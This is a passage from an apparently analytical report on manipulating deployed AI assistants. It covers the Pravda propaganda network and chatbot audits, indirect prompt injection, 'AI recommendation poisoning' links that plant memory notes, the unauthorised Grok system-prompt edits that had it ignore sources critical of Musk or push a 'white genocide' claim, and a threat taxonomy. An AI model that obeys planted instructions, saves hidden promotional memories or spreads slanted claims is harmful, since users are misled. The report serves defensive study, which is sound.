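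As with spun models, the lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no attack has happened. Commercial developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't search it for poison. Attackers also have trouble checking whether an attack worked. They have to wait for the developer to train and release a new model, and if the trigger does nothing, they can't tell whether a filter removed their text, post-training erased its effect, or the developer never collected it.

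## Web text and links written to change what assistants say

Many assistants look things up before they answer, so a web page can change what they write without being in a model's training data. Attackers also get feedback sooner than they would by poisoning the training data, because they can question an assistant that searches the web as soon as the search engine lists their page, and rewrite the page if the answer doesn't suit them.

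### Two ways outside text changes an answer

An assistant with web search turns the user's question into a search query, picks some of the results, and pastes passages from those pages into the model's input. The answer usually links to those pages. Some assistants also have a memory, where they save short notes, such as a preference for formal replies, to use in later conversations.

Suppose a user asks whether Norvane, the invented maker of the recalled heaters, has a good safety record. The assistant might find a page with the false claim that a regulator cleared the heaters, and repeat it. The model has then summarised its source accurately, but the source is wrong. The page might instead contain an instruction to the model to leave out the recall, which is prompt injection if the model follows it.

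A false claim in web text could mislead a human reader too, but a person who noticed an instruction to the assistant would ignore it. The defences also differ, because finding a fact-check may lead an assistant to correct a false claim but won't stop it from following an instruction.

### The Pravda network

The dispute over false content has centred on the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages, copying it from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to the AI Incident Database's copy of a NewsGuard report (2025), the network started in April 2022, and the French government agency Viginum traced it to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, estimated that the sites published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Yet one of the English-language sites had fewer than 1,000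 visitors a month. NewsGuard later counted 370 sites in the network, of which 286 were active in April 2026.

The American Sunlight Project concluded that the sites were probably meant for machines, and called the tactic *LLM grooming*. The term covers both text that enters training data and text that an assistant finds by searching. The sites' lack of readers is only weak evidence that they were meant for machines, because copying articles automatically takes little effort and the network may just be bad at attracting people.

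Leaked documents provide more direct evidence of intent for another Russian organisation, the Social Design Agency, which is under US, UK and EU sanctions. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи* summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 73 of these documents. One plan for Germany included about 200,000 web pages and monthly edits to at least 100 items, partly to "train" six AI platforms. The documents describe what the agency wanted to do but don't establish that any assistant changed its answers.

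NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested the assistants themselves. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The systems included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Perplexity. NewsGuard chose 15 false claims that the network had spread and put each to every chatbot in three ways:

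- An *innocent* prompt asked about the claim neutrally.
- A *leading* prompt assumed that it was true and asked for details.
- A *malign* prompt tried to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards.

The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.55% of the 450 responses, refuted it in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%. In 56 responses, or about 12%, they linked to Pravda articles that spread false claims. Those links are good evidence that the chatbots found the articles by searching. When a chatbot repeated a claim without a link, it could have got it from the network, from the Russian media that the network copies, or from the prompt itself.

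### A second study with a much lower rate

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed the idea of grooming in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* in October 2025. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim, 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, and four did both.

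Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to *data voids*, which are topics that reliable sources hardly cover. If a user asks about an invented event that only the Pravda sites describe, a search may return little else. To test this, they compared three kinds of question and asked each question 32 times.

| Kind of question | Questions | Answers | Answers that cited Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
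| Well-known claims that the press had widely debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Obscure claims close to Pravda's own stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (13%) |

This pattern fits the data-void explanation well, but it comes from only 13 questions. Repeating a question 32 times gives little evidence of how the chatbots would answer others.

The averages also hide large differences between the chatbots. Copilot made 28 of the 34 citations to Pravda sites, citing the network in about 27% of its answers. Grok made the other six, and ChatGPT and Gemini made none. Yet Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers, which accounted for 14 of the 21 errors. Data voids may explain Copilot's citations, but the study offers little evidence about why Gemini was wrong. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out hallucination.

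A data void also doesn't rule out manipulation, because an attacker has the best chance of influencing an assistant on a subject that nobody else has written about. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not the Western press has covered the subject, whereas a campaign aimed at voids would concentrate on obscure stories. Their point about the network's intentions is fair, but a network that publishes millions of articles will fill some voids without aiming to, and users get the same false answer either way. Lawfare describes some of these failures as side effects of false stories that spread widely online, and others as the result of deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems.

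### How the questions produce the difference

Much of the gap between 33% and 5% comes from the malign prompts, which made up a third of NewsGuard's audit and which the later study left out. NewsGuard did not publish separate results for the three kinds of prompt. However, Walter and Muros (2025), in *Fact check*, obtained an unpublished figure of around 16% for neutral and leading prompts. If $m$ is the rate for malign prompts, then

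$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 16\% + \tfrac{1}{3}\times m = 33.55\%$$

and $m$ is about 69%. The wording of the article also allows another reading, in which 16% is a share of all 450 answers. The rates would then be 24% for neutral and leading prompts and 53% for malign ones. On either reading, the headline figure depends heavily on how many of the prompts asked for misinformation. With the first pair of rates, an audit with one malign prompt in a hundred would have reported under 17%.

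Malign prompts measure how easily a propagandist could use a chatbot to write false articles, but not what a chatbot tells someone who wants to know the truth.

The wording of the other questions mattered too. NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. He hadn't, because the app was never available in Ukraine, but six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise. Alyukov and colleagues asked for a yes or no answer on whether he had banned it, which invites the chatbot to check the claim.

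The two studies also scored answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. In the latter study, about a third of the answers that cited Pravda without supporting the claim treated its sites as one side of "conflicting reports", which could still leave a reader unsure whether an invented story was true.

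Questions also go out of date. NewsGuard had already published its report when Alyukov and colleagues ran their test on 22 April 2025, so a search for those claims could turn up a refutation. In November, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) described an informal retest in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the claims from NewsGuard's report and linked to fact-checkers. Publishing an audit's questions partly fills the voids the audit found, so researchers would need new claims each time to measure whether assistants have improved in general.

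### Measurements from 2026

Tests in 2026 again produced very different rates. The think tank Demos took 50 claims from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation under EU and US sanctions that Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded in 2021. Demos asked five models about these claims in English, German and French (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*). In 16.6% of the answers, the models endorsed the claims, repeated them uncritically or presented them as a legitimate part of the debate. They rejected or debunked claims in 52%, and in another 30.9% they discussed the subject without mentioning the sanctions on the source. The models gave about 3,000 answers in total, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

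Some of the models Demos tested were small or old. OpenAI replied that its model, GPT-4.1 Mini, had since been retired and had been available only through the API. Mistral said the test used a raw model rather than its finished product. These are reasonable objections to applying the figures to today's consumer assistants, although businesses also build products on models they reach through an API.

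In April, NewsGuard tested Le Chat, Mistral's assistant, on ten false claims about the war in Iran from Russian, Iranian and Chinese sources. The Decoder's *Mistral's Le Chat spreads Iran war disinformation* reports that the assistant repeated the claims in 50% of its English answers and 56.6% of its French ones. Each language had 30 answers, from ten claims and three kinds of prompt, so the difference is two answers. In one answer, Le Chat cited a French Pravda site for an invented typhus outbreak on an aircraft carrier.

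GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports the highest rates. It deliberately tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on data voids, which are subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude repeated false or contested claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of its 128 answers, and Mistral did so in 71% of its 128. These rates aren't directly comparable with NewsGuard's because they include contested claims as well as false ones. The two models are quite different but had almost the same result, which suggests that the choice of subject mattered more than the choice of model.

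| How the testers chose their questions | Date | Answers | Share that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda claims, a third of the prompts malign | March 2025 | 450 | 34% |
| Yes-or-no questions, some on well-known claims | April 2025 | 416 | 5% |
| New claims about a war, a third of the prompts malign | April 2026 | 30 in English | 50% |
| Claims from one sanctioned outlet | July 2026 | about 3,000 | 17% |
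| Subjects with little mainstream coverage | October 2026 | 256 | 70–71% |

Chatbots cite the Pravda sites themselves less often than these rates might suggest. The German broadcaster NDR found that chatbots named the network as a source in response to two of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

The evidence is mixed on whether the language of a question matters. Euronews (2026) reports a study by Policy Genome in which it affected how likely an answer was to contain propaganda. Ridl describes a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue in which the sources that chatbots cited depended heavily on the subject of the question but little on its language. Questions about NATO or peace talks led to pro-Kremlin links far more often than questions about Ukrainian refugees. The findings may both be right, because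 the first study examined the claims in the answers and the second examined the links.

None of these tests used a sample of the questions people really ask, so they don't show how often ordinary users see such claims. American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimated that chatbots give at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month in the EU. It started from survey data on how many people get news from chatbots and used Google searches to estimate how many of them ask about Ukraine. The final step requires the share of those answers that Russian sources influenced, and the audits disagree about that share. Using 5% instead of 17% would cut any such estimate by about 70%.

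### Text that acts as an instruction

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker could leave instructions in text that someone else's assistant would later read. They called this *indirect prompt injection*. The attack needs no access to the model and very little technical skill. Early work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing.

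Researchers demonstrated the attack on Bing's chat assistant, which ran on GPT-4, on code-completion tools, and on applications they built for the purpose. Bing's assistant could read whatever page was open in Microsoft's Edge browser, and instructions on that page affected it even when the user couldn't see them. An attacker could also email instructions to an assistant that reads the inbox, or trick a user into pasting them.

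Greshake and colleagues warned that injected instructions could make an assistant summarise a document wrongly, hide certain sources or insert undisclosed advertising. In their tests, the model sometimes ran further searches for evidence to support the injected claim, so a manipulated answer could include more links than an unmanipulated one. These individual demonstrations showed that the attack was possible but did not measure how often it would succeed.

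They also warned that an injection could copy itself into an assistant's memory and so outlast the conversation. Memory was then an add-on for ChatGPT, but it is now built into assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Attackers have also moved beyond demonstrations and stolen an AI vendor's keys through its automated testing system. Ordinary companies have started to use injection for marketing.

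### Recommendation poisoning

Microsoft (2026) described a marketing technique in a report of 10 February and named it *AI recommendation poisoning*. Many websites have a button for summarising the page with AI, which is a link that opens the user's assistant with a message already filled in. In the cases that Microsoft found, the message contained both a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company, for example as a trusted source for future conversations. Users who click the button get the summary and may never notice the instruction.

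Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct messages of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services and food. All the senders were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive messages were meant to make assistants save whole passages of advertising copy, with product features and selling points. Microsoft traced the trend to free software that website owners can install, which its makers promote as a way to get cited by assistants.

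The report counts distinct messages, not people who received or clicked them. It also covers only links that passed through email, although the buttons are mostly on websites, so 31 companies is probably a small part of the total. The harm to users depends on several further steps, for which there is much less evidence:

| Step | What Microsoft reports |
|---|---|
| Companies publish the links | 50 distinct messages from 31 companies |
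| Users click them | No figures |
| The assistant saves the note | A demonstration with an invented website; success varies by assistant and over time |
| Later answers favour the company | No measurements |

Microsoft illustrates the last step with a hypothetical finance chief who signs a contract worth millions after a biased recommendation. Microsoft also says that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in Copilot. A saved note could plausibly affect later answers, since assistants' memory is designed to do that. Researchers could easily measure the effect by putting the same questions to accounts with and without the note and comparing how often the assistant recommends the company that the note promotes.

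Even a weak effect could matter, because a note persists until someone deletes it, whereas a false web page affects an answer only when the assistant retrieves it. Microsoft also points out that if an assistant has learned to trust a site with a comment section, it may trust whatever strangers write there.

Companies can also influence assistants less deceptively through *generative engine optimisation*, which adapts search marketing to AI, for instance by writing pages for assistants to find or by editing Reddit discussions and Wikipedia entries. Demos warned that states could adopt these methods, though it did not accuse firms in this business of working for governments. Publishing an accurate product page for assistants is open advertising, whereas a hidden instruction to remember the company uses the customer's account to give an order the customer never chose to give.

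### Why prompt injection may never go away

People usually compare prompt injection to *SQL injection*, an old attack on websites that store information in a database. A visitor types part of a database command into a form, and a badly written site runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

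The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that this comparison is dangerous. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explains that a language model has no such separation. It receives the system prompt, the user's question and the retrieved pages as one sequence of tokens, and calculates

$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are all the tokens so far, and $x_{n+1}$ is a possible next one. Any earlier token can affect the result, whoever wrote it. A developer can put markers around a retrieved page to label it as data, and can train the model to prioritize instructions outside the markers. Both make an attack harder, but the markers are just more tokens in the same sequence, and some unusual wording may overcome the training. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection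 as completely as programmers fixed SQL injection.

He is also wary of filters that block known attack phrases, because an attacker can word the same instruction in endless ways. He advises assuming that some injections will succeed and limiting what they can do. One rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges while reading it. An assistant reading a stranger's email, for example, shouldn't be able to send the user's files anywhere. Ordinary software can enforce this limit even when an injection succeeds.

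The rule works less well against manipulated output. An assistant with no tools can still write a slanted summary, and the only privilege left to remove is its ability to read the page.

Links that fill in a message put text where the user's own words normally go. Marking web pages as data doesn't help if the software has already labelled that text as the user's. To apply Willison and Bista's rule, an assistant could treat a message from a link as the website's text until the user edits or confirms it. It could still give the user the summary but refuse to save anything to memory on the website's behalf.

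Microsoft lets Copilot users view and delete their saved memories or turn the feature off. This helps after an attack, but only if users check a settings page, and a planted memory that calls a website a good source for finance looks much like a preference the user might have expressed. Users could judge a memory more easily if Copilot notified them as it saved it and named the site the request came from. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation. The answer may reveal the planted memory, but a model can also give a convincing reason that doesn't mention it.

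### Choosing and ranking sources

Separating data from instructions does not protect an assistant from pages that contain deliberate falsehoods. The assistant also has to decide which sources to use and how much weight to give them. GDI suggests that assistants exclude sites linked to hostile states, using a regularly updated list. Developers can also exclude such sites from training data. *TildeOpen LLM (2026)* describes a model whose makers removed websites under EU sanctions and the Pravda network before training.

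NewsGuard doubts that such lists are enough, because the network keeps adding domains and the same claims also appear on the sites it copies from. A list still makes the operation harder, since each new site has to appear in search results before it is useful. It would also have excluded the source in the Demos test, which had been under sanctions for some time and kept appearing under its own name.

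An assistant should also avoid counting copies as separate confirmations. Suppose a claim has prior odds of 1 to 100 of being true, and an independent report makes it three times as likely. Five independent reports would raise the odds to

$$\frac{1}{100}\times 3^5 = 2.43$$

or about a 71% chance that the claim is true. If all five sites copied one article, there is only one report, and the chance is about 3%. Models don't carry out this calculation explicitly, but an assistant that finds the same story on five seemingly unrelated sites may present it with more confidence than it should. Search software can reduce the problem by grouping near-identical articles and passing on only one, though translation and rewriting make copies harder to recognise.

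Ranking can't help when no reliable source exists. Alyukov and colleagues recommend that search engines attach warnings to searches that fall into a data void and pass those warnings on to assistants, and that news organisations cover neglected subjects before propagandists do. Until reliable coverage exists, the assistant can tell the user that it found the claim only on sites it has no reason to trust. NewsGuard's audit would probably have scored some such answers as non-responses, which made up 18% of the total. For a newly invented story, though, they may be the most accurate answers available.

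## The unauthorised change to Grok's instructions in May 2025

Someone who can edit a product's system prompt can slant its output without training the slant into the model's weights or planting web pages for the assistant to find. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice blamed the behaviour of its assistant, Grok, on unapproved edits to its instructions. One edit protected Musk from criticism, and the other made Grok bring up one of his favourite political claims.

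### What an edit to a system prompt does

If someone changes the stored system prompt, every user's next conversation starts with the new version. Users usually see no sign of the change because the screen shows only their question and the answer. Developers train models to follow the operator's instructions, so an attacker who controls the system prompt doesn't need prompt injection.

A few paragraphs of instructions can have a large effect on a model's output. Willison (2026) notes in *55 posts tagged "system-prompts"* that OpenAI used custom instructions to create ChatGPT's study mode, which tutors users instead of just giving them answers. He also quotes Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 5, which includes information about the export controls behind the suspension of Fable 5 and instructs the model to describe them fairly. This is an ordinary way to inform a model about events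 after its training, but someone who rewrote that paragraph could make the model give every user a false account of those events.

An instruction can also have effects its author didn't expect. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, says in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts.

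### The February instruction to ignore critical sources

In February 2025 a user asked Grok 3 to name the biggest spreader of disinformation on X, Musk's social network, and to share its instructions. According to Euronews, Grok called Musk "a notable contender" and revealed an instruction to "ignore all sources" that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation.

Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the edit on 23 February. He wrote that an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had made it without asking anyone for confirmation (Reason, 2025). He also said that the employee thought the change would help and that xAI reversed it once users reported it (The Decoder, *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims*, 2025). Euronews asked the question again and got the answer "Elon Musk", which is good evidence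 that the instruction was gone.

Nobody outside xAI seems to have confirmed who made the edit. If Babuschkin is right, a single employee could change Grok's output for everyone, and xAI's internal checks didn't catch the edit before users noticed it.

### "White genocide" in unrelated conversations

On Wednesday 14 May, Grok's account on X started to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about other subjects. Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025) describes the claim that white South Africans face a genocide as misleading and frequently debunked. Musk had often made such claims. On Monday 12 May, the Trump administration had brought a small number of white South Africans to the United States as refugees.

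One user had asked how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, and another had asked about a baseball player's salary. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show and asked, "is this true?" Grok replied with a paragraph about attacks on white farmers, according to Cheddar's *Grok chatbot focus on South African politics was unauthorized*. Golbeck concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response, because Grok's answers kept making nearly identical points, while chatbots' answers normally vary a lot.

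The replies to Golbeck and others described the claim as controversial or debated rather than true. This could still mislead readers by presenting a debunked claim as an open question, but people mainly noticed that the replies were unrelated to the questions they had asked.

The behaviour stopped within a few hours and many of the replies were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, then posted an explanation late on Thursday, nearly two days after the change. xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to the reply bot's prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, had directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". The change violated xAI's policies and circumvented its review process for prompt changes, the company said.

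xAI did not name the person or explain how they got around the review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that it also didn't say what had happened to those involved. Cheddar's report says only that "someone" made the change, while a later Associated Press version in The Star's *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial politics was 'unauthorised'* (2025) attributes it to an xAI employee. xAI's promise to stop employees from editing the prompt without review also points to an insider. But an outsider using an employee's account could have made the same edit, and the public statements don't give enough detail to exclude that.

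Grok gave conflicting explanations, which don't help establish what happened. Its answer to CNBC was that nobody had programmed it to promote the claim. Other users got the answer that its creators had instructed it to address the subject, according to The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok linked unrelated queries to white genocide*. The next day its answer was that a problem in its training data was responsible, as quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Musk's Grok giving unsolicited comments about 'white genocide' in South Africa*. A model can copy an instruction that is in its current input, as Grok did in February, but the text doesn't show who put the instruction there. After someone removes the instruction, the model's explanation can only be a guess or a repetition of what people have written about the incident.

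### Whether xAI's new measures worked

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change. It also promised checks to prevent employees from editing the prompt without review, and a team that would respond around the clock to bad answers that automated systems missed.

A worse failure followed less than two months later, when Grok posted antisemitic tropes and called itself "MechaHitler". Czopek (2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend, xAI had changed its published instructions to tell Grok to "not shy away from" politically incorrect claims, provided they were well substantiated. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI attributed the failure to an update to other code at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which brought old instructions back into use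 for the bot on X. The update was live for 16 hours.

The old instructions included a line telling Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people. Willison reports in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line does not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. He attributes its absence to xAI's practice of updating the GitHub files by hand. If xAI's explanation is right, those files did not include all the instructions Grok was following during the incident.

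| Measure | Did xAI carry it out? | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Published prompts | Yes, at least until November 2025, with gaps | It exposed some changes but not the July instructions |
| Review of prompt edits | No public evidence | No later unauthorised edit seems to have become public |
| Monitoring around the clock | No public evidence | The July update stayed live for 16 hours |

No other unauthorised edit is known, which is slight evidence that the review requirement works, though outsiders would not know about a successful secret edit. The July failure suggests that reviewing edits to the prompt file is not enough, because other code can change what the model receives. Sixteen hours is also a long time for a team meant to be on duty day and night, especially when the posts were public.

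The monitoring has not stopped every bad post since then. In March 2026, X was urgently investigating racist posts that Grok had written in response to users' prompts, according to OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). No monitoring team could prevent all such posts, and the report doesn't show how quickly the team reacted to these.

It is unclear whether xAI still keeps its published prompts up to date. The Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) found that the company regularly released the full prompts for several Grok products, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published nothing comparable for their leading models. In April 2026, however, Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI lab publishing the prompts for its chat products. He may have overlooked xAI's files, or xAI may have stopped updating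 them.

### What a published prompt can prove

A published prompt records the instructions a company claims to give its model. With a dated history, outsiders can check that claim against later events, as Willison did in July, and test old versions. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under system prompts that xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*. The instructions did affect the answers. By 11 July, more than half had moved to the right and about a third, mostly on social issues, to the left, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

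Users can't verify that the model receives the published text, because they can't look inside the company's servers. xAI's files are also templates, according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, so software fills in parts of them before the model reads the result. Even a complete and accurate prompt wouldn't reveal a slant in the model's weights or in the web pages it retrieves.

Users can ask an assistant to print its system prompt and compare the result with the published version, but the comparison is weak evidence either way. The model may misquote its prompt, and an assistant with web search could recite a published prompt that isn't the one in use. Willison passed on a report that Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of the assistant, refused to show its prompt. He then added that a display error might have hidden the text, or that the model might have been searching the web and finding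 the prompt for ordinary Grok 4.

A better test is to put the same questions to the live product and to the same model running with the published prompt. A consistent difference would show that something besides the published prompt affects the live answers, but not what it is. xAI adds its own prefix to API requests, which complicates the test, though it publishes that prefix too.

Willison recommends that xAI's software publish each new prompt automatically when it goes live. That would prevent gaps like the one he found in July if it captured the final text from every part of the system. xAI would still control that software, so outsiders could be sure only if an independent auditor compared the published text with what the servers send.

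### An intruder, an employee or the owner

The same slanted answer can come from an intruder, an employee acting alone or a decision by the company's owner. Only the first two are attacks, because the owner has the right to change the instructions. If xAI's account is accurate, the February and May edits both count as attacks, even though the employee who made the February edit reportedly meant to help. The July failure was an accident, if xAI's explanation of it is right.

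Musk has also openly changed Grok's answers. When Grok's answer to a question about the greatest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation and disinformation, he promised to "fix that by morning". The answer then changed to low fertility rates, in line with his own views, according to WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). By 2026, xAI was advertising Grok 4.20 as the only "non-woke" AI, according to Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*. Users may be misled as much by an authorised slant as by an unauthorised one.

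Outsiders can't tell these cases apart by reading Grok's answers, and the company that holds the records may have a reason to call an embarrassing change unauthorised. Both edits suited Musk's interests or opinions. This is consistent with an employee wanting to please him or with an order that the company later disowned, though there is no public evidence of such an order. A log of who wrote and approved each change would help settle the question if someone outside the company could inspect it and the people named in it couldn't alter it.

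Requiring a second person's approval makes it harder for an intruder or a lone employee to change the prompt, but it doesn't constrain an owner who can order staff to approve a change. Publishing the prompt could reveal the owner's instructions, but only if the owner lets the company publish it accurately. The investor Paul Graham raised this concern in May, before xAI gave any explanation, writing that it would be bad if those in control "editorialized on the fly".

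### How a milder change might go unnoticed

The May edit was easy to notice because it made Grok bring up the same subject in unrelated public replies. Golbeck thought a mistake by its author had triggered the response far more often than intended. The February edit was more selective and still let Grok name Musk as a contender. Users caught it because Grok let them read the instruction.

No comparable case of a mild, selective edit is known, so any estimate of how long one would last is inference. It would probably last much longer. Suppose that someone told an assistant to be slightly kinder about Norvane, the invented heater company, whenever a user asked about it. If favourable answers rose from a share $p_1$ to a share $p_2$, a tester would need roughly

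$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent answers from before the edit and the same number from after it. The constants give the tester an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For a rise from 50% to 60%, $n$ is about 385. An ordinary user might ask about Norvane once or twice, in a private conversation that nobody else can compare with their own, and a tester would first have to suspect that Norvane was the subject.

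Someone with access to the live prompt can still easily find a mild instruction, because it is written in plain language. The company's software could also compare the text sent to the model with the last approved version every few minutes and alert several people to any difference. That check would work equally well for crude and mild edits, as long as the person making the edit couldn't also change the approved version or turn off the alert.

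## Threat categories for a deployed language system

Grok's users noticed the May edit because the replies were so odd, but the owner of a stolen API key often learns of the theft from a bill. A company that runs a product on a language model has to plan for both. Its best controls depend on where an attacker gets in and what access they need beforehand, and the table compares the eight cases on these points. An *incident* is supported by an admission, an investigation or a live demonstration. An *allegation* depends on evidence that outsiders can't check. In an *experiment*, researchers carried out the attack themselves.

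| Case | What the attacker gained | Point of entry | Access needed beforehand | Who suffered | How it came to light | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Use of a restricted model | A vendor's environment | A contractor's permissions | Anthropic; no known harm to others | A source told Bloomberg | Incident; the route is an allegation |
| Stolen credentials and resale | Model use at someone else's expense | A customer's key or cloud account | A leaked or stolen credential | Account owners and targets of later attacks | Prohibited content and large bills | Incidents |
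| Distillation campaigns | Training material for a competing model | Thousands of accounts, many run by resellers | Money and false identities | US developers; some resellers' customers | Anthropic compared traffic across accounts | Allegation |
| Tests of safeguards | Answers the developer meant to block | The user's message | Ordinary use of the model | Nobody in the tests | Testers reported their results | Experiment |
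| Model spinning | Slanted text about a chosen name | The training process | Control over training | Nobody in the tests | Researchers published the method | Experiment |
| Poisoned documents | A hidden behaviour or preference | Pretraining data | The ability to publish text that a developer collects | Nobody in the tests | Researchers published the method | Experiment |
| Web text and links | False or promotional answers | Web pages, links and memory | The ability to publish a page or link | People who trust the answers | Audits, and a review of links in email | Incidents; nobody has measured the effect of saved notes |
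| Grok's instructions | A chosen message in many users' answers | The system prompt | The ability to edit it | Grok's users | Users saw odd replies and read the instructions | Incident; xAI named nobody |

Some of these labels are simplifications. For example, Microsoft's claims about the people it named are still allegations, and attackers have also bypassed safeguards outside tests.

### Seven categories

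The point of entry is the most useful basis for categories, because each one needs its own control. Mythos Preview and the stolen keys belong together, even though the contractor apparently shared access willingly and the key owners did not. In both cases a system accepted permissions that belonged to someone else. The access cases therefore give three categories:

- With a *borrowed or stolen identity*, an outsider uses another person's or company's permissions.
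- In *evasion of regional and volume limits*, a customer hides where it is or how much it uses, usually behind many accounts. The accounts may be new and fully paid for, with no victim whose key has gone missing.
- In *defeat of safeguards*, someone with ordinary access gets an answer that the developer meant to block.

The output cases give four:

- *Altered weights* are the work of an attacker who trains or changes the model and gets others to use it.
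- *Poisoned training data* is text that the attacker supplies while someone else does the training.
- *Altered standing instructions* are edits to the system prompt by someone without the right to make them.
- *Planted input* is text that the attacker leaves where the model will read it while answering. It may contain a false claim or an instruction.

Some attacks could fit more than one category. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's slanted summaries are poisoned training data when a victim trains on them, but a victim who downloads their finished model gets altered weights. A note that a marketing link plants in an assistant's memory works much like a standing instruction for one user. It still counts as planted input because the company could have stopped it by checking where the text came from, while a review of edits to the system prompt would not have caught it.

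One attack can also prepare another. The group that attacked about thirty AI companies started with planted input in a vendor's testing system and eventually obtained the vendor's keys. Resellers use stolen keys to give distillers access to models, and a distilled model may lack its teacher's safeguards, so its users may not need to bypass any. An attack on output can also give access to blocked content. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes poisoned training data that makes a chosen word work as a universal jailbreak.

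For this reason, it's better to label each step of an attack than to give the whole incident one label. In the attack on the testing system, prompt injection made a theft possible, and a statistician who recorded only one of the two would miss the other.

### How the existing lists classify the cases

Security teams mostly use three published lists. One is AI 100-2, the taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues wrote for NIST, the US standards agency. The current edition dates from March 2025. NIST's publication page notes an error on one page to be corrected in a future revision, but no newer edition seems to have appeared, and the OECD.AI Policy Navigator (2026) still described the 2025 edition in May 2026.

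In early August, OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation for software security, published a new edition of its list of the ten main risks for language model applications. The third list is ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques and case studies from the US non-profit MITRE. It is growing quickly. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) gives 66 techniques for the September 2025 version, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 for November. The latter also mentions a further update, version 5.4.0, in February 2026.

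| Case | NIST AI 100-2 | OWASP 2026 | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | No class | No close entry | Valid accounts, partly |
| Stolen credentials and resale | No class | Unbounded consumption, for the bill | Valid accounts; a case study |
| Distillation campaigns | Model extraction, loosely | Unbounded consumption, for the copying | Replication of a model through queries |
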